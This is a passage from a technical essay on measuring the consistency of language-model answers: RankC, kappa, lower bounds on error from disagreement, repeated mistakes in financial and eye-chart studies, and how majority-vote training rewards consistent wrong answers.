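They concluded that larger models were more accurate but not more consistent across languages, although RankC rises with each increase in model size. The rise looks small partly because two random rankings of ten candidates would already score about 16% on average. Consistency did improve more slowly than accuracy. From the smallest model to the 3-billion-parameter one, RankC's margin over this random level grew from about 7 points to 9, while accuracy's margin over random guessing grew from about 11 points to 16.

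RankC is not independent of accuracy either. A perfectly accurate model ranks the right answer first in both languages. With ten candidates, this guarantees a score of at least 79%, even if the model ranks the other nine in opposite orders. Across the nine models Qi and colleagues tested, average RankC and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. Better training in many languages could raise both, so the correlation does not prove that accuracy produced the differences in RankC, but it gives no support to their claim that the two are independent. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still describes RankC as a measure that does not conflate consistency with accuracy.

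An experiment on editing a model's knowledge has the same ambiguity. Qi and colleagues edited BLOOM-3B to favour false statements in English, such as that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. The change carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese, which had high RankC scores with English (52% and 49%), but much less to Hungarian and Greek (26% and 24%). This suggests that RankC measures shared knowledge, but accuracy would have predicted the same pattern, because BLOOM-3B was also more accurate in Spanish (41%) and Vietnamese (38%) than in Hungarian (16%) and Greek (20%). Testing two languages with equal accuracy and different RankC scores would separate the two explanations.

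Later results on size are mixed. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, replaced the subject of an English sentence with its name in another language, such as the Arabic name for Paris in "Paris is the capital of ...". They used a version of RankC to compare the model's five most probable completions before and after the swap. They found that scale brought only limited gains in consistency in models with up to 10 billion parameters.

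By contrast, *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that consistency across languages rises from 0.35 to 0.64 between Google's Gemma models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. It attributes this to larger models becoming better at representing relations and retrieving facts, beyond matching names across languages. Those abilities should also raise accuracy, so the size of the rise does not show how much of it is separate from accuracy.

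*MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, found that more accurate models tended to be more consistent, with exceptions. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o was less accurate than several open models with more than 20 billion parameters, but its consistency was similar or better. Differences in accuracy alone cannot explain this result, but it could have occurred if GPT-4o often repeated the same label.

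### Three explanations for a trend

Consistency can rise or fall with model size because stability itself changes, because accuracy near 100% affects the arithmetic, or because the set of remaining errors changes.

Arithmetic is the easiest explanation to check. Researchers can use each model's counts of the four outcomes to calculate how much consistency its accuracy would produce by chance. They can also hold the small model's kappa fixed and calculate the mismatch expected at the large model's accuracy, as with Qwen3 above. If the prediction matches the result, they don't need to assume that the larger model is more stable. With S's kappa, L would lead S in raw consistency by even more than it does.

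A change in errors is harder to detect because it can move consistency in either direction. Consider one hard question as a model improves. If the model has a probability p of answering any given wording correctly, and its results on different wordings are independent, one of two answers will be right and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p):

| Chance of a right answer | Chance that exactly one of two answers is right |
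|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% |

The model starts out consistently wrong, becomes erratic, and ends up consistently right. If a larger model is erratic on many hard questions that a smaller one got consistently wrong (a move from the top of this table to the middle), its overall consistency may fall because it has learned something. A still larger model that gets those questions consistently right (the bottom of the table) will look more consistent again. Agreement among wrong answers can also rise just because a model corrects its scattered guesses before its consistent errors.

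To detect this, researchers need each model's results on the same set of questions, so that they can compare consistency within groups of questions of similar difficulty. If the trend disappears within the groups, the mix of questions is the likely cause. Selecting the questions that L got wrong and checking how S answered them would be a poor substitute, because it picks out questions on which L happened to be unstable. In 12 of the 16 pairs in which L made a mistake, exactly one answer is right, so the two answers must disagree.

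If a larger model's answers varied less than a smaller model's on questions of the same difficulty, and the drop was greater than its accuracy predicts, that would be evidence of a real change in consistency. Repeating each wording several times would show whether the gain comes from less sensitivity to wording or from less random output. For free-text answers, the researchers would also need the answers themselves, because labels such as "wrong" don't show whether a model repeated a mistake or made a new one.

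The most useful new data would come from giving L a harder test. If L were 40% accurate on it, and the spread of difficulty were similar in both tests, L's results could be compared directly with S's. L would also make enough errors to measure. A kappa on correctness close to S's 0.58 would suggest that L's kappa was lower on the original test, at 0.33, because those questions were too easy for it.

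## What can be measured without correct answers

Chance levels, conditional scores, kappa on correctness and error-incoherence all require knowing which answers are right, but consistency is most useful for questions that have no answer key. Without one, evaluators can still measure raw consistency, compare it with the agreement between runs on identical text, and use any disagreement to calculate a minimum error rate.

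### What disagreement proves

If a model gives different answers to two equivalent questions, at least one of the two is wrong, so:

average error ≥ disagreement rate/2

Model S disagrees with itself on 50% of pairs, so at least 25% of its answers are wrong. Model L disagrees on 15%, so at least 7.5% are wrong. Their true error rates are 60% and 10%. The minimums are lower because they count neither error when a model gives the same wrong answer twice, and only one error when it gives two different wrong answers. If r and t are the shares of pairs in these two cases, the gap is r + t/2, which is 35 percentage points for S and 2.5 for L. Incoherent probabilities similarly imply a minimum squared error.

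With more than two variants, the error rate on a question is at least the share of answers that differ from the most common one. In Hariprasad's medical study, Gemma 2 had a majority score of 0.888 on MedQA and Llama 3.2 had 0.776, so they were wrong at least 11% and 22% of the time, respectively. Their actual error rates were 60% and 51%, so Gemma 2 had the lower minimum but the higher error rate.

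Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, points out that two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, while complete agreement doesn't rule out any level of accuracy. Disagreement sets a maximum on error only for yes-or-no questions, where one of two different answers must be right. If two experts disagreed on 50% of such questions, their average error rate would be between 25% and 75%. With four options, both answers can be wrong, so the average could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

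A stronger minimum requires an assumption. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, studied pairs of yes-or-no classifiers whose errors on any given item are independent and equally likely. For k options and a disagreement rate D, the same reasoning gives:

minimum error = (k − 1)/k × (1 − √(1 − kD/(k − 1)))

This raises the minimum only to 32% for S and 7.9% for L. To catch classifiers that always give the same label, Madani and colleagues combine the bound with the error on labelled training data.

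Under a still stronger assumption, the disagreement rate equals the error rate. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, trained image-recognition networks twice with different random seeds and found that the two copies disagreed about as often as each was wrong. They prove that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that an answer given by 70% of them is right 70% of the time. Suppose a share q of the networks answers yes. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If yes is right with probability q, a network picked at random is wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).

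For S and L, this method would estimate errors of 50% and 15%, not far from the true 60% and 10%. But the method can fail badly for language models. Ding analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the most common answer, which implies a disagreement rate of about 20% or less. Yet the most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, and still wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed.

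### How common repeated mistakes are

In the financial study by Zhang and colleagues, 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.80. They took 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the CFA exam for investment analysts, the CMT exam on market charts, and FinQA, which requires calculations from company reports. For each kind of change, one model wrote three variants and another checked them.

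| Question set | Wrong answers | Consistently wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

The scoring partly explains why 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical across all variants, and why raising the threshold hardly changed the results. On multiple-choice questions, identical answers to the original and its three variants score 1, and a three-to-one split scores 0.59. No score lies between these two, so only identical answers can reach 0.80, and moving the threshold within that range does not affect these questions. The number of consistent errors with non-identical answers, 271, equals the number of consistent errors on FinQA, so the 77.7% seems to be the multiple-choice share of the consistent errors.

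Repeated mistakes occurred with every kind of change. The table gives the share of all observations that were consistent and wrong.

| Change to the question | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text added | 9.7% | 7.8% |
| True context added | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| Question paraphrased | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| Symmetric conditions swapped | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| Wrong options reworded | 3.5% | 5.5% |
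| Options reordered | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Reasoning prompt varied | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Question translated | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Option labels replaced | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Question negated | 6.3% | 0.2% |

The high rates for irrelevant text may come from the questions rather than the irrelevant text itself. None of the 67 consistent errors in that row had identical answers, which suggests that they all came from FinQA.

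Repeated mistakes can be even more common in image tasks. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, showed eye charts to four commercial models through their chat interfaces. The charts contained 61 copies of the letter E, and the models had to say which way each one pointed. On four of the charts every E pointed the same way, so a reliable reader should give one answer 61 times. Wasif and colleagues measured how often the models did so, whether or not the answer was right. These are the results in the models' default fast mode:

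| Model | Self-consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100% | 97.0% |
| Claude | 100% | 76.3% |
| Grok | 98% | 64.1% |
| Gemini | 96% | 43.0% |

Gemini read the chart of right-facing letters almost perfectly but correctly identified only 11% of left-facing letters, 1.4% of downward ones and none of the upward ones. In most of its errors, it answered "right". Claude correctly identified every downward letter but no upward ones, because it usually read "up" as "down".

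This is an easier consistency test than rewording a question. All 61 answers come from one response to one image, so a single misreading can produce 61 matching mistakes. The accuracy figures also include charts with mixed directions, which the consistency score leaves out. Even so, all four models would have passed a consistency check, just as repeated runs can make a biased judge look reliable.

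### Labelling a random sample

Experts can estimate the number of repeated mistakes by answering a random sample of the questions, as long as the sample is representative and the experts are right. Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this before relying on consistency in a new field. The sample should not be too small. If about 6% of highly consistent answers are wrong, as in their data, a random sample of 50 such answers will contain no errors about one time in 20.

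The unlabelled questions can make the estimate more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference, which starts with a cheap substitute for the true score and corrects it with the labelled sample:

estimate = average substitute score on unlabelled questions − average of (substitute − true score) on labelled questions

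The estimate is right on average even if the substitute is poor, because the second term removes the substitute's average error. Half the disagreement rate can serve as the substitute for the error rate. For S, the unlabelled questions give 25%. On average, the labelled sample shows that this is 35 points too low, so the estimate is 60%.

The gain in precision depends on how many errors show up as disagreements. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses this gain as an effective sample size, the number of labelled questions an ordinary estimate would need for the same precision. With a very large unlabelled set, 100 labelled questions would have an effective sample size of about 125 for S and 355 for L. The gain is larger for L because few of its errors are repeated.

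### Extrapolating from questions with known answers

If experts cannot answer any of the questions, evaluators can measure how consistency relates to accuracy on easier ones and assume the same relationship holds for the harder ones. *Operadic consistency* (2026) tested a related method on questions that require several steps of reasoning. It fitted a line relating consistency to accuracy for eleven models, then predicted the accuracy of a twelfth from its consistency alone. The predictions were off by about 3 points on average. But all twelve models answered the same questions, so the result supports extrapolating to a new model, not to harder questions.

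The financial study suggests that extrapolating to harder questions would underestimate the error. On CFA Level 1, 52% of wrong answers were inconsistent. Level 2 had 225 inconsistent errors, so the Level 1 ratio would predict 434 errors in total, but there were 542. The same calculation would predict 108 errors on FinQA, where there were 327. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that a model's most common answer was wrong much more often on harder questions. Evaluators can check for such a trend by grouping the questions with known answers by difficulty, although the trend may not continue beyond the hardest group.

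### Choosing variants that expose repeated mistakes

Asking a model a changed version of a question can reveal a repeated mistake without an answer key, if making the same mistake both times produces incompatible answers. For example, a model that reads every E on an eye chart as pointing right will give the same answers when the chart is turned upside down, although they should reverse. But a model that always reports the opposite direction would pass every such test, because its answers do reverse. The method therefore catches only the mistakes that the variants were designed to expose.

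Reordering answer options exposes a model's preference for certain positions. Ding gave two models 48 GPQA questions, with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of questions, and the figure for its smaller version was 35%. Reordering cannot expose a mistaken belief about the content, which may explain why consistent errors remained when Zhang and colleagues reordered the options. Negating the question nearly eliminated consistent errors for Claude Opus 4.5 but not for GPT 5.5.

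A second model can also serve as a check if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently. But in the financial study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, about six times the 45 expected if their errors were independent.

Wasif and colleagues compared each model's answers with the most common answer across all models, modes and operators. Agreement with that answer correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.998) across eight combinations of model and mode. For Gemini in fast mode, agreement was 44.2% and accuracy 43.0%. Agreement tracked accuracy because the most common answer was usually right. If most of the models had shared a mistake, the most accurate one would have scored worst, and researchers could not have detected this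 from the agreement figures alone.

### Consistency as a training or selection target

A consistency target rewards a repeated wrong answer as much as a repeated right one. If S gave matching wrong answers in the 30 pairs where its wrong answers now differ, its raw consistency would rise from 50% to 80%, while its accuracy would stay at 40%. If it also repeated the wrong answer in each of the 20 mixed pairs, its consistency would reach 100% and its accuracy would fall to 30%.

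Selecting a model by consistency can also favor the less accurate one. In one of Ding's comparisons on GPQA, GPT-4.1 had higher average agreement than its smaller version (89% against 82%), but its most common answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%).

Developers often train models with a majority-vote reward, in which the model answers a question several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that for a single question, this pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and found that agreement among the model's answers rose much faster when it was rewarded for matching the majority than when it was rewarded for being correct, without a matching gain in accuracy.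 Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that only models with extra training in mathematics made lasting improvements under the majority-vote reward. Qwen2.5-3B improved at first on science questions, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output.

Training on many questions at once can avoid this collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) shows that less than 1% of the change in a model's answer to a question comes from training on that question, because all questions update the same parameters. Wrong votes that push the model in unrelated directions mostly cancel out. When the researchers reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the expected direction of the update stayed the same. When they instead chose which 20% to reverse by a rule based on answer length, the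 update's similarity to the correct direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means identical.

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of reward and tested it on MATH-500. The accuracy of single answers rose by 24 points with majority-vote rewards and 26 points with correct-answer rewards. But the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, and to 84.5% with correct-answer rewards. Majority-vote training therefore mainly made the model more likely to give the answer it already gave most often.

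During that training, the gap between the majority-vote reward and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points. In the run that used correct answers, it stayed at 9 to 10 points. Developers can track this gap on a small labelled set. If it widens, more of the model's reward is coming from wrong answers that its samples agree on.
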